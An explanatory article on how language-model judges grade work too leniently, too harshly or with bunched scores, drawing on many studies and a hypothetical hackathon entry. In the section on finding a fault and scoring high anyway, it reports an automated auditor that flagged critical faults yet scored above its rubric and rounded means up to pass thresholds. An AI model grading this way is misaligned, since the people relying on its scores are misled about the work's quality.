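# Leniency and bunched scores in language-model judges, and how they affect the grading of thin or poorly specified work

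## How a language model grades a submission

A language-model judge is a language model that scores, classifies or compares pieces of work. The work, or submission, may be an essay, a computer program, a project description, or an answer that another language model wrote. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives a single formula for it, in which the model takes the submission combined with some context, such as a prompt template, and generates an evaluation. The evaluation can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. The survey adds that this basic process does not guarantee a reliable result.

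Language-model judges became common because the alternatives work badly at scale. Human experts read carefully, but they are expensive and not always consistent. Older automatic measures count the words a text shares with a reference text, which is a weak guide to the quality of a story or a set of instructions. A language-model judge can grade thousands of submissions cheaply and give a reason for each score.

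Researchers and companies that build language models use judges to test their models and to produce the reward signal for training. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists educational feedback as another use, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes health settings in which models check responses against criteria written by experts. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) note in *LLJ Cards* that social scientists also use the method. *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?* (2025) proposes language models as supplementary judges for hackathons, which are short project-building contests. Devfolio's *How we built an AI hackathon judge while preserving human taste* describes a system that the company ran on one hackathon's entries, leaving the decision to a human panel.

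### One grading call

In a hypothetical hackathon with 200 entries and a handful of human evaluators, the organisers ask a language model to give every project a whole number from 1 to 10, based only on the team's written description. One entry, Pantry, has a three-sentence description: "Pantry looks at a photo of your fridge and plans a week of meals. It runs on a recognition model that we trained ourselves. The app works and is ready to launch."

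Grading Pantry takes one call to the model, in which one block of text goes in and another comes out. The input starts with the task, which is what the organisers told the teams to build. The rubric comes next, listing the criteria and describing better and worse work. The team's three sentences follow, and then instructions on which scale to use, whether to give reasons and how to lay out the reply. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is about as short as such prompts get. It describes the model as an expert evaluator, sets a scale of 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and specifies step-by-step reasoning followed by a whole number.

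A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so the written reasons can influence the score only if they come first. Even then, they are not a dependable record of how the model arrived at the score. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in their paper on the open-source grading framework *Autorubric*, describe such explanations as after-the-fact rationalisations and find mixed evidence on whether extra reasoning improves grading.

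A holistic rubric yields one overall score, while an analytic rubric splits the work into criteria and scores each separately. Autorubric is analytic and makes a separate call for every criterion, so two judges and five criteria need ten calls. For each criterion, the judge returns a verdict (met, unmet, or "cannot assess") with a sentence or two of explanation, and ordinary code then combines the verdicts by weight. The third verdict matters for an entry like Pantry, since nobody can assess technical execution from three sentences. The score depends on how the code treats this verdict. If Pantry meets two of three equally weighted criteria and the judge cannot assess the third, it scores 100% if the code skips that criterion and 67% if the code counts it as zero. With the plain 1-to-10 prompt, the judge has to give a number whatever the description contains, so the score doesn't show how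 the judge treated missing information.

The Thai bar examination provides a real example with higher stakes. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave each of 26 language-model judges the exam question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's essay. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero. Each judge returned one of eight quality tiers, a score in half points within that tier's range, and a justification in Thai. Three trained human examiners graded from the same four documents.

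### Scoring alone and comparing

The organisers could instead show the judge two projects and ask which is better. The answer ranks the projects but doesn't show how good either one is, since the better of two bad projects still wins. To decide whether Pantry deserves any prize, the organisers need a score for Pantry on its own.

Absolute scores are hard to give consistently, for people as well as models. In *Designing a Better Judging System*, Athalye asks whether a project that one evaluator scores 7 out of 10 is better than a different project that another evaluator scores 4, or whether the second evaluator is harsher. Athalye helped organise HackMIT, a student hackathon where the average evaluator saw about 5% of the projects, and argued for replacing scores with comparisons and a statistical model that turns them into a ranking. A language model can read every entry, which solves the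 coverage problem but not the consistency problem, because it normally grades each project in a separate call without seeing the others. Scoring 200 projects takes 200 calls, while comparing every pair takes 19,900, although a ranking model can work with far fewer comparisons.

A judge that compares two submissions directly can find differences it misses when scoring them separately. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers one at a time gave identical scores to 67% of pairs. When it directly compared the answers in 3,662 tied pairs where one was better, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and reached 78.5% accuracy. However, *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that judges generally did worse at comparing than at scoring on software engineering tasks. The order in which the two submissions appear can also bias a comparison.

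### Grading with and without a reference answer

A reference answer is a correct or model answer that the judge sees next to the submission. It makes the judge's task closer to checking for a match than to judging whether the submission is good. In *GPBam*, a benchmark of 81 German public-law cases, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had three judges score each essay against a reference solution, which averaged about 7,000 words, and took the median score. As controls, the judges also graded the reference solutions, which scored 100 out of 100. Solutions to the wrong case and texts that merely repeated the facts of the case scored 0. So a judge with a detailed reference answer can withhold credit from text that has no content of its own.

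Judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference answer, according to earlier work cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). The same study shows that a judge relying on references alone gives low scores to correct answers that the references omit. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that agreement between pairs of judges among 11 open models rose from 76.6% to 81.4% when the judges saw a reference answer, though judges can agree on a wrong grade.

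A language model judging a hackathon has no reference answer, because there is no single correct project. It grades using the rubric, the project description, and whatever it learned in training about what good projects sound like.

### What can go wrong with Pantry

Suppose an experienced human panel tries out every project. The panel finds that Pantry is a few mocked-up screens and gives it a 2. That 2 is Pantry's reference score, the standard for measuring the judge. The judge gave Pantry a 6. Three different faults can cause this gap.

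One is leniency, which means the judge's average is higher than the panel's. If the panel averages 5 over all 200 projects and the judge averages 6.5, the judge is lenient by 1.5 points. A single generous score is not enough to show leniency. The opposite, severity, is also common. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), only one of the essay judges was lenient, by 30 points on a 1,000-point scale, and the harshest was 189 points below the human graders.

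A judge can also compress its scores into a narrower range than the panel's. If the panel's scores run from 2 to 9 and the judge's only from 5 to 9, for example, the judge's scores understate the differences between the projects. Subtracting 1.5 from every score would correct the leniency but not the bunching.

The last concerns the sentence "The app works", an unverified claim that the judge has not checked against any code but may treat as fact. Devfolio warns that a judge asked only how good something is may reward confident prose. Even a judge that is harsh on average and spreads its scores widely can do this. Pantry is also a thin submission, with too little evidence to settle how good it is, so the judge has nothing to weigh the claim against.

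### A straight-line model of the judge

A simple equation separates leniency from compression:

J = a + bQ + noise

J is the judge's score and Q is the reference score. The number a shifts every score by the same amount. The number b sets how far the judge's score moves when the reference score moves by one point. Noise is whatever remains. A perfect judge would have a = 0, b = 1 and no noise. Here are two imperfect ones, with the noise left out:

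| Reference score Q | Judge with a = 2, b = 1 | Judge with a = 4, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 |

The judge with b = 1 is lenient by two points on every project and keeps the gaps between projects the same as the panel's. The judge with b = 0.5 halves those gaps. At b = 0, all projects would get the same score.

If the noise averages out to zero, leniency equals a + (b − 1) × the average of Q, so a alone gives the leniency only when b is 1. The judge with a = 4 and b = 0.5 is lenient by 1.5 points (4 − 2.5) on a field of projects that averages 5, but severe by half a point (4 − 4.5) on a group of finalists that averages 9. Whether a compressed judge looks lenient therefore depends on how good the work is.

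A shift in scores caused by a judge's leniency does not harm a ranking as long as the same judge grades every project. But the five judges in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, differed in leniency by about a third of the whole range of ability. Someone who re-scores a model with a new judge of unknown leniency therefore cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a more lenient judge.

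Compression alone does not destroy the order of the projects either. Discrimination, the ability to give better work a higher score, depends on the size of b relative to the noise. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes scoring in a similar way. The judge forms an impression equal to the true quality plus an error, and cut points turn that impression into one of the available scores. The cut points can also give projects of different quality the same score. With a = 4 and b = 0.5, projects worth 5 and 6 come out at 6.5 and 7, and both round to 7.

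The noise term can include errors that the judge repeats on every run. The line predicts a 5 for Pantry, and the judge gave it a 6. If the extra point came from "The app works", the judge might well award it every time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* mentions two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly related to a human panel's scores. The equation has no term for unchecked claims, so their effect is counted as noise, or as part of *a* if every team makes them.

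Some papers, such as *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), instead predict the human score from the judge's score, so a positive offset means that the judge scores too low.

### Accepting and rejecting

Many judges return only a yes or a no: is this answer correct, does this app work? Two rates describe such a judge. The true positive rate is the share of valid items that it accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of invalid items that it rejects. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on a model's answers to legal questions, and the results fill four cells:

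| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Humans found 72.0% of the answers correct and 28.0% incorrect. The judge accepted 85% of the answers that humans found correct (its true positive rate) and rejected 97% of those they found incorrect (its true negative rate). It was stricter than the humans, and rejected some answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified.

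Overall agreement, 88.3% in this case, can be high even when a judge is useless. If 180 of the 200 hackathon apps work, a judge that answers "yes, it works" every time agrees with the panel on 90% of them. Its true positive rate is 100%, but its true negative rate is zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators report both rates.

The two rates also determine the straight line. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the share of items a judge accepts equals, on average, a + b × the share that are valid, where a is 1 minus the true negative rate and b is the sum of the two rates minus 1. In their example, the true positive rate is 90% and the true negative rate is 70%, so a = 0.3 and b = 0.6. This judge accepts 42% of the items if 20% are valid, and 84% if 90% are valid. The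 crossover is at 75%. When the valid share is lower than that, the judge accepts a larger share of the batch than is valid.

### Why human scores serve as the reference, and where they fail

A machine can supply Q for a sum or a program with a full set of tests. The quality of an essay or a hackathon project is largely what competent people would conclude after examining it carefully, so evaluators rely on trained humans to judge it.

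Those humans disagree, sometimes by a lot. In the Thai bar study, the three examiners gave one answer 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. It reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law, and the regulation does not make clear how many points to deduct for that omission. Three of the model judges gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. A 5.5 is 4.5 points too generous by the first examiner's standard and 2.5 points too harsh by the third's. On the ten answers to the other two questions, Akarajaradwong and colleagues found the humans as consistent with one another as those three judges were.

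German law examiners show the same spread. Zubaer and colleagues cite a study in which many markers regraded the same answers, and the highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. Averaging several people's marks gives a steadier reference. In *BenGER* (2026), another German law benchmark, human reviewers of the same solution differed by 23.9 raw points on average, while the judge's mean score was within 0.01 points of theirs. Matching averages don't show whether the judge and reviewers agreed on individual solutions, and Chehbouni and colleagues point out that agreement with a reference is only one part of a measurement's validity.

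Errors in the human scores also distort the estimate of b. An essay can fall in the bottom fifth because it is weak or because a harsh marker graded it. A judge with no compression would therefore still score that group somewhat above its human marks, and the top group somewhat below, so its scores would look more compressed than they are. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that its judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below, and it treats both figures as upper bounds for this reason.

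## Leniency: scores above what the work deserves

Leniency, the judge's average minus the reference average, is the same thing as the mean signed error over all n submissions:

leniency = (1/n) × Σ (J − Q)

Suppose the hackathon panel gives Pantry a 2 and two other projects a 5 and an 8, while the judge gives all three a 6. The judge's errors are +4, +1 and −2, which average +1, so it is lenient by 1 point. Averaging the errors without their signs gives the mean absolute error, 2.3 points, which measures how far off the judge is but not in which direction. A judge whose errors cancel out can have a large mean absolute error and no leniency.

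A high score is lenient only if the work deserves a lower one. If the hackathon attracts experienced teams and the panel's average is 8, a judge that also averages 8 is not lenient. A low pass mark is a separate problem from leniency. If the organisers send every project with a 4 or more to the final, weak projects will get through even when every score is accurate, and the remedy is to raise the pass mark rather than change the judge.

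A strict reference is harder to rule out, because J − Q is the same whether the judge is generous or the panel is strict. Averaging several markers' scores helps, and so does written feedback, which shows whether the panel had good reasons for a low score.

### Evidence of leniency

The largest gap comes from the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles public procurement disputes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on the written part, in which candidates draft a legal judgment on an unseen case. The official committee marked the models' answers out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. The researchers then had GPT-4o grade the same answers, giving it criteria from the committee's documentation and the correct legal analysis.

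| Paper written by | Committee, total | Judge, total | Committee, legal provisions (of 30) | Judge, legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee's average was 25 and the judge's was about 88, so the judge was lenient by 63 points. It also barely separated the papers, with 5 points between the best and the worst compared with the committee's 29, and it put a different paper first. For the two stronger papers, the judge and the committee were only a point apart on style and language, so nearly all of the gap was about substance. A strict committee might explain part of the gap, but Claude's paper cited articles of law that do not exist, and it is hard to see how strictness could explain the judge's 28 out of 30 for that. Still, this was one older judge marking three papers.

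*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap between model and human scores, using a much larger human panel. Five language models each wrote an explanation of why some types of merchant are riskier than others for a payment network. Each model then scored all five texts ten times, and 26 payment-industry experts scored them with the same rubric, without knowing which model had written which. The models' scores averaged 0.46 points above the experts' on a ten-point scale, and were higher in 23 of the 25 pairings of judge and text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own text 1.14 points above the experts and Grok 4 scored its own 1.03 points above, while GPT-5.1's score for its own text almost exactly matched theirs.

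These judges ranked the five texts in largely the same order as the experts did, so they could still tell better work from worse. The texts were also good, with expert averages from 7.73 to 8.88, so most of what looks like generosity in a score of 8.5 reflects the quality of the work.

The same study shows why comparing judges with each other is a poor way to measure leniency. Wang and colleagues compared each judge with the average of the other four, so the differences for any text add up to zero. If all five judges are two points too generous, the comparison doesn't reveal it. GPT-5.1 looked severe by this measure because it scored its own text 0.33 below the other judges, but the experts agreed with it.

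More recent models can be lenient too. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, with language models playing both counsellor and client. Fifteen counselling experts also rated the sessions from 1 to 5. The judges' average scores for overall quality were higher than the experts' by between 1.17 points (Claude Opus 4.8) and 1.93 points (Gemini 3.5 Flash), a large gap on a five-point scale. But Claude Opus 4.8 was not lenient on every question. Its average for partnership, which concerns how collaboratively the counsellor works with the client, was only 0.02 points below the experts'. The individual experts agreed only weakly with one another, so their average is a reasonable reference but not a firm one.

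The evidence from university marking is more mixed than the Times Higher Education headline *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) suggests. The article reports on *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026), in which Kay, Rutherford and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays under four prompting conditions. The human average was 66.1 out of 100. ChatGPT's average was higher in seven of the eight combinations of version and prompting condition, although one of those differences was too small to distinguish from chance.

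In the eighth combination, GPT-5.1 Instant had only the rubric and the essay, and it marked 3.6 points below the humans. When the researchers kept the same rubric but gave it the same essays one after another in a single chat, it marked 7.3 points above the humans, a swing of nearly 11 points. Kay and colleagues suspect that the marks drifted upwards as the chat went on, but they did not test this. Both models still averaged roughly 2 to 5 points too high when the prompt included human marks, with or without the markers' feedback.

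The article also mentions a 40-mark gap between an AI grade and a human one. That gap was for a single criterion, the essay's organisation. For whole essays, the judge's mark ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above it. Only one person marked each essay, so some of the largest gaps may be due to the human marker's error.

### Evidence of severity

The largest of these tests points the other way. *LLM Judges as Raters* is a pre-registered audit, whose author fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays by American students (the provider withdrew access to the twelfth partway through). Every judge scored every essay three times, so differences between judges cannot be due to one receiving weaker essays.

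The range already mentioned, from 30 points above the human scores to 189 below, comes from the Brazilian essays. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge, and the other eleven were harsher than the humans. Six scored more than 100 points below the humans, and the average over all twelve was 88 below.

The human scores for these essays come from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, and the data doesn't include who the markers were or how many there were. If those markers were generous, the judges look harsher than they are. Using different human scores as the reference would make all twelve judges look more lenient or harsher together, but it wouldn't change the 219-point gap between the most lenient judge and the harshest.

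The English essays have a better reference, because two trained people marked each one and their average scores differed by at most 1% of the score range. All eleven judges gave lower average scores than the human markers on all four sets of essays. Averaged over the four sets, the gap ranged from 12% of the score range for the mildest judge to 31% for the harshest. The choice of markers is very unlikely to explain gaps this large.

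Severity of this size matters wherever there is a pass mark. If the pass mark for the Brazilian essays were 600, Amazon's Nova Lite would fail 56% of all the essays despite their passing human scores. On one of the English sets, the equivalent figure for the median judge was 66% when compared with one trained marker and 4% when compared with the other.

A judge's correlation with human scores doesn't reveal leniency, because correlation ignores any constant shift in the scores. On the Brazilian essays, it was 0.50 for the lenient judge and 0.53 for the harshest. Repeating the call and averaging the results makes the score steadier but doesn't move it towards the human one.

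Nor is severity a fixed trait of a model. Llama 3.3, the lenient judge on the Brazilian essays, was 19% of the score range below the humans on the English ones. Replacing the five-part Brazilian rubric with a single overall score made some judges much harsher and others more generous, on the same essays. New versions of a model also shifted the scores, in no consistent direction:

| Change of version | Shift in average score (of 1,000) |
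|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see a fall of 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. (The figures compare the services as the provider ran them, so a change in the surrounding software could account for part of a shift.)

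The audit capped the judges' replies at 100 tokens, or a few dozen words, which left no room to reason before giving a score. Judges that write out an assessment first might be more or less severe.

### What "systematic optimism" can mean

Both the merchant study and the essay audit tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. It scored its own merchant text 0.20 points higher than the experts did, but its scores averaged 56 points below the human scores on the Brazilian essays and 22% of the score range below them on the English ones. Whether it is a lenient judge depends on the task, the prompt and the reference scores.

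With those specified, "systematic optimism" means that a particular judge, used in a particular way on a particular kind of work, scores above the reference on average and does so again on a fresh batch. The Polish and counselling results may fit that description. On this evidence, it is not true of language models in general. If an organiser's judge is already harsh, taking 20 points off every score as a precaution because of the Polish study would make it even harsher.

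How lenient a judge looks also depends on the mix of work it grades, because a judge that compresses its scores looks lenient on weak work and severe on strong work. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report on psychology exams at three UK universities, compared marks from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with the official ones. All three models gave several points too many to essays that humans had marked at 50, and several too few to essays marked at 75. On average, the models' marks matched the human marks somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s.

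Across the studies, judges were most clearly lenient where language models had written the submissions, as in the Polish exam, the merchant texts and the counselling sessions, and most clearly severe on essays by school students. This might be more than a coincidence, because language models write fluent, well-organised text and judges may give too much credit for that. OpRaise found that judges tended to give higher marks to essays that were longer or had more complex sentences or a wider vocabulary, while these features had a negligible relationship with human marks.

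However, the studies also differ in task, scale, prompt and reference, so authorship may have nothing to do with it. And the judge in *Beyond Case Law* graded model-written answers more strictly than human raters did. A proper test would have the same judge score human and model texts that a panel considers equally good.

### Finding a fault and scoring high anyway

A judge can give a high score because it missed faults in the work. This seems to largely explain the Polish judge's high scores, since its written feedback overlooked many of the weaknesses the committee had listed. A judge can also describe a serious fault correctly and still give a score that hardly reflects it.

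Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *The Last Human-Written Paper*. They converted 23 machine-learning papers into structured packages of claims, code, evidence and records of failed attempts, planted five known faults in each package, and ran an automated auditor on it. The auditor is a language-model agent that lists the problems it finds, scores the package on six dimensions and reports an overall mean. It caught 95 of the 115 planted faults, including every claim that cited a non-existent experiment.

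The auditor's scores did not fully reflect the faults it found. One planted fault was a claim recommending an approach that the package's own records listed as a dead end. In 22 of 23 cases the auditor flagged this as critical, yet the score for the relevant dimension did not fall to the level that the rubric prescribes for a critical fault. In 17 of the 23 packages, the auditor also rounded the overall mean up just enough to pass the acceptance threshold.

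These are two separate errors. The rounding is an arithmetic mistake that happens to favour the submission, while the high dimension scores show that the auditor gave too little weight to its own criticism. Both can be detected by checking the scores against the rubric, without a human panel. Without human scores for the packages, however, the auditor's leniency in the sense of J − Q is unknown.

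A rubric may cap the score at 2 out of 5 for work with a critical fault, but in an ordinary grading call that cap is only an instruction in the prompt, so the model can still give a higher score. The model lists the problems and then writes a number, and no program checks that the number follows from the list. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model should supply the findings and ordinary code should work out the verdict.

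The counselling judges show a similar gap between parts of an assessment and the whole. Six of the 18 sessions came from a counsellor model that had received only minimal instructions, and the experts thought poorly of them:

| Average score (1 to 5) | Partnership | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.09 | 2.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.00 | 4.03 |
| Fable 5 | 1.94 | 4.44 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.50 | 4.72 |
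| GPT-5.5 | 2.61 | 4.61 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash was harsher than the experts on partnership but gave the same sessions nearly full marks overall. This is partly because Kiuchi and colleagues asked for each score in a separate call, so the model had no record of its low partnership score when it rated overall quality. But it had the same transcript for both ratings, and a counsellor who barely works with the client should not score near the top of the scale. In their written reasons, the judges often credited a respectful tone, a coherent structure and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts objected to premature advice and shallow attention to emotion. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest to the experts' concerns in its reasons, but its overall scores were still more than a point too high.

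*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) calls this kind of failure "Evaluation Illusion". The judge writes a sophisticated critique but bases its score on surface features such as formatting, fluency and a confident tone. The paper's main example is an investor pitch for a tutoring company in China. The plan depends on for-profit tutoring of school pupils, which China banned in 2021. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, and neither mentioned the ban.

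At that point the judges had missed the fault. The researchers then made each judge write down relevant background knowledge and its own likely biases before building a rubric and scoring. This revealed the ban. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave a 3.7, but Gemini stayed at 9.9 and credited the pitch with turning policy constraints into a competitive advantage. Only Gemini's score fits the definition of leniency well, because Gemini had the decisive fact and did not change its score.

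The wider study covers 105,600 evaluations of writing by 32 models, but its evidence for the illusion is indirect. Song and colleagues compared ordinary scoring with the knowledge-first procedure for two of those models, and the judges agreed less under the knowledge-first procedure. For texts by DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43. The researchers infer that the agreement under ordinary scoring came from shared surface impressions.

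The fall may also have happened because each judge wrote its own rubric under the new procedure, and judges with different rubrics will disagree more whatever their scores are based on. This effect is strong. When the researchers gave the judges the same rubric headings, that restored 62% of the total agreement. They reply that agreement rose for educational and academic writing, where there are settled standards, and fell slightly for literature. This suggests that the added knowledge had some effect. But comparing judges with one another cannot show leniency, for the same reason as in the merchant study.

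### Does training for agreeableness explain leniency?

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like replies that are encouraging and agree with them. This training may also lead the models to grade too generously. If it were the main influence on scores, chat models would normally grade leniently.

The essay audit is a serious problem for this explanation. Its judges came from the Claude, Nova, Llama and Qwen families, all widely used as assistants, and nearly all of them were harsh, so training of this kind is not enough to make a judge lenient. The results from Kay and colleagues also count against the explanation. GPT-5.1 Instant went from severe to lenient when it received the essays in a single chat, even though its training was the same in both conditions.

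When Wang and colleagues hid the authors' names in the merchant study, the judges' average leniency only fell from 0.46 to 0.43 points. This weakly suggests that politeness explains little of the leniency, since a polite judge should become stricter when it doesn't know who wrote the work. But the authors were other language models, and a judge might treat a named student differently.

Training for agreeableness might still raise every score, even if other influences, such as a literal reading of a demanding rubric, lower it by more. The harsh judges would then be even harsher without that training. None of these studies can rule this out, because none compares the same model as a judge before and after the training that made it an assistant. Another useful test would vary who submits the essay. If agreeableness matters, a judge should give a higher score when the prompt says "this is my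 essay" than when a teacher submits the same essay for marking. The audit's judges received essays from a grading program, with no author present to please, so they may have been more severe than a chatbot would be when a student pastes in an essay and asks what mark it would get.

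## Compression: scores too close together

A judge compresses its scores when they rise by less than one point for every point of quality, which means b is below 1 in the straight-line model. Suppose the hackathon judge follows J = 3 + 0.3Q. Projects that the panel scores at 2, 5 and 9 then get 3.6, 4.5 and 5.7. The judge is harsh by 0.7 points on average, but it scores the weakest project 1.6 points too high and the strongest 3.3 points too low.

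This judge agrees with the panel only on projects that deserve about 4.3, which is a ÷ (1 − b). It scores weaker projects too high and stronger ones too low, and the error grows with distance from 4.3. If the organisers ask for whole numbers, the judge gives only 3, 4, 5 or 6 to projects that deserve anything from 1 to 10.

### Other reasons for similar scores

A lenient judge with a = 3 and b = 1 adds three points to every project and keeps the gaps between them. On a scale that ends at 10, though, it runs out of room:

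| Panel's score | Lenient judge, capped at 10 | Compressed judge, 3 + 0.3Q |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 10 | 5.7 |

The capped judge separates the weak projects as well as the panel does, but it gives everything worth 7 or more the same score. It could be used to weed out bad entries but not to choose a winner. The compressed judge shrinks every gap by the same proportion. A straight line through the capped judge's four scores also has a slope below 1, about 0.76. Either fault can therefore produce a slope below 1, but a plot of the judge's scores against the panel's shows which one it has.

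Scores can also be close because the pieces of work are similar in quality. The experts' average scores for the five merchant texts differed by only 1.15 points, so an accurate judge would have bunched its scores too. Without reference scores, nobody can tell whether close scores reflect similar work or compression.

Random noise can hide compression, because it spreads a judge's scores out without making them follow quality any better. The slope of the fitted line is

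b = r × (SD of J ÷ SD of Q)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If a judge's scores vary as much as the panel's but correlate with them at only 0.4, then b is 0.4. The scores don't look bunched, but only a small part of their variation has to do with quality. Relative to the judge's average, weak projects still come out too high and strong ones too low.

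### When compression changes the order

Without noise, even a judge with b = 0.3 puts every project in the right order. If each score also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6, the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85.

If two projects are worth 5 and 7, a judge with b = 1 gives them expected scores 2 points apart, which is 2.4 times the error, and puts them in the wrong order about 1% of the time. With b = 0.3, the expected scores are only 0.6 points apart, or 0.7 times the error, and the judge gets the order wrong about 24% of the time.

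If the noise had shrunk from 0.6 to 0.18, in proportion to the gap, the figure would have stayed at 1%. So compression damages a ranking only when the noise doesn't shrink in proportion.

### Generous and harsh judges that compress

Compression can accompany leniency. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), several early ChatGPT models used a mark scheme to mark three solutions to each of 18 physics questions. The intercept of the line fitted to each model's marks, which is the predicted mark for work a human would give zero, ranged from 31 for ChatGPT-o3 to 88 for ChatGPT-o1. On a 100-point scale, an intercept of 88 leaves only 12 points between a worthless answer and a perfect one.

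Compression can also accompany severity. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared five judges with trained raters on 258 essays by school students learning English. The raters had scored six traits of each essay, such as grammar and vocabulary, from level 1 to level 5. The judges were three language models and two versions of Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted level instead of writing text. All five scored too low on average, by between 0.8 and 1.3 levels, and their slopes ran from 0.29 to 0.44. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every group of essays too low, but it was least harsh on the weakest group, which it scored 0.6 levels too low, compared with 1.1 levels for the strongest.

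These judges rarely used the top of the scale and used the bottom more often than the human raters did, which does not fit the common description of compression as staying near the middle of the scale. Levels 4 and 5 made up 36% of the human labels but at most 9% of any judge's scores for a single trait. The human raters put only one of 1,548 trait scores at level 1, while the judges put between 30 and 376 there.

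Jev still ranked the essays fairly well. One version's scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the average of the two raters' scores, the same as the correlation between the raters themselves. This comparison slightly favors Jev, because an average of two raters' scores is less noisy than one rater's scores.

### The study of 761 university assignments

The OpRaise report on marking at three UK universities showed that models marked weak essays up and strong ones down. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) gives the full analysis and quantifies the effect.

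The 761 psychology assignments came from 125 students at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham, who submitted them between 2022 and 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. They included exam answers, coursework essays and research reports, and each had an official mark out of 100. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked every assignment in a separate call, at temperature zero and without marked examples. The researchers used 153 assignments to choose each model's prompt from 27 versions, and measured accuracy on the other 608.

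The slopes were 0.30 for Claude, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.25 for GPT. When two assignments were 10 points apart in the human marks, the models' marks were typically 2.5 to 3 points apart. An essay worth 75 would finish only 6 to 8 points ahead of one worth 50. The average errors show what this does to each group of students:

| Human mark | Average error of the models' marks |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
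| 50 to 59 | +2.9 |
| 60 to 64 | −1.7 |
| 65 to 69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

All three models were also slightly harsh on average at every university, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. This matches the judge with J = 3 + 0.3Q, which is severe overall but generous to the weakest work. In the UK system a first-class mark starts at 70, so many students with first-class work would have dropped a class.

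A low slope can come from bunched marks or from marks that vary but disagree with the humans', and the study has an example of each. Gemini's marks at Cambridge had 46% of the spread of the human marks, and their rank correlation with them was 0.58. Multiplying the two gives a slope of about 0.27. Claude's marks at Nottingham had 83% of the human spread, so they were hardly bunched, but their rank correlation was only 0.46, which gives a slope of about 0.38. Both slopes are approximate because the formula uses the ordinary correlation rather than the rank correlation. Spreading out Claude's marks at Nottingham would help little, because most of the problem is that Claude disagrees with the humans about which assignments are better.

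Random variation between runs did not cause the compression. Each model marked 165 assignments five times, and 87% to 99% of the assignments kept the same degree class, depending on the model. Averaging the three models' marks did not remove the compression, and stretching the marks to match the human spread increased the average error.

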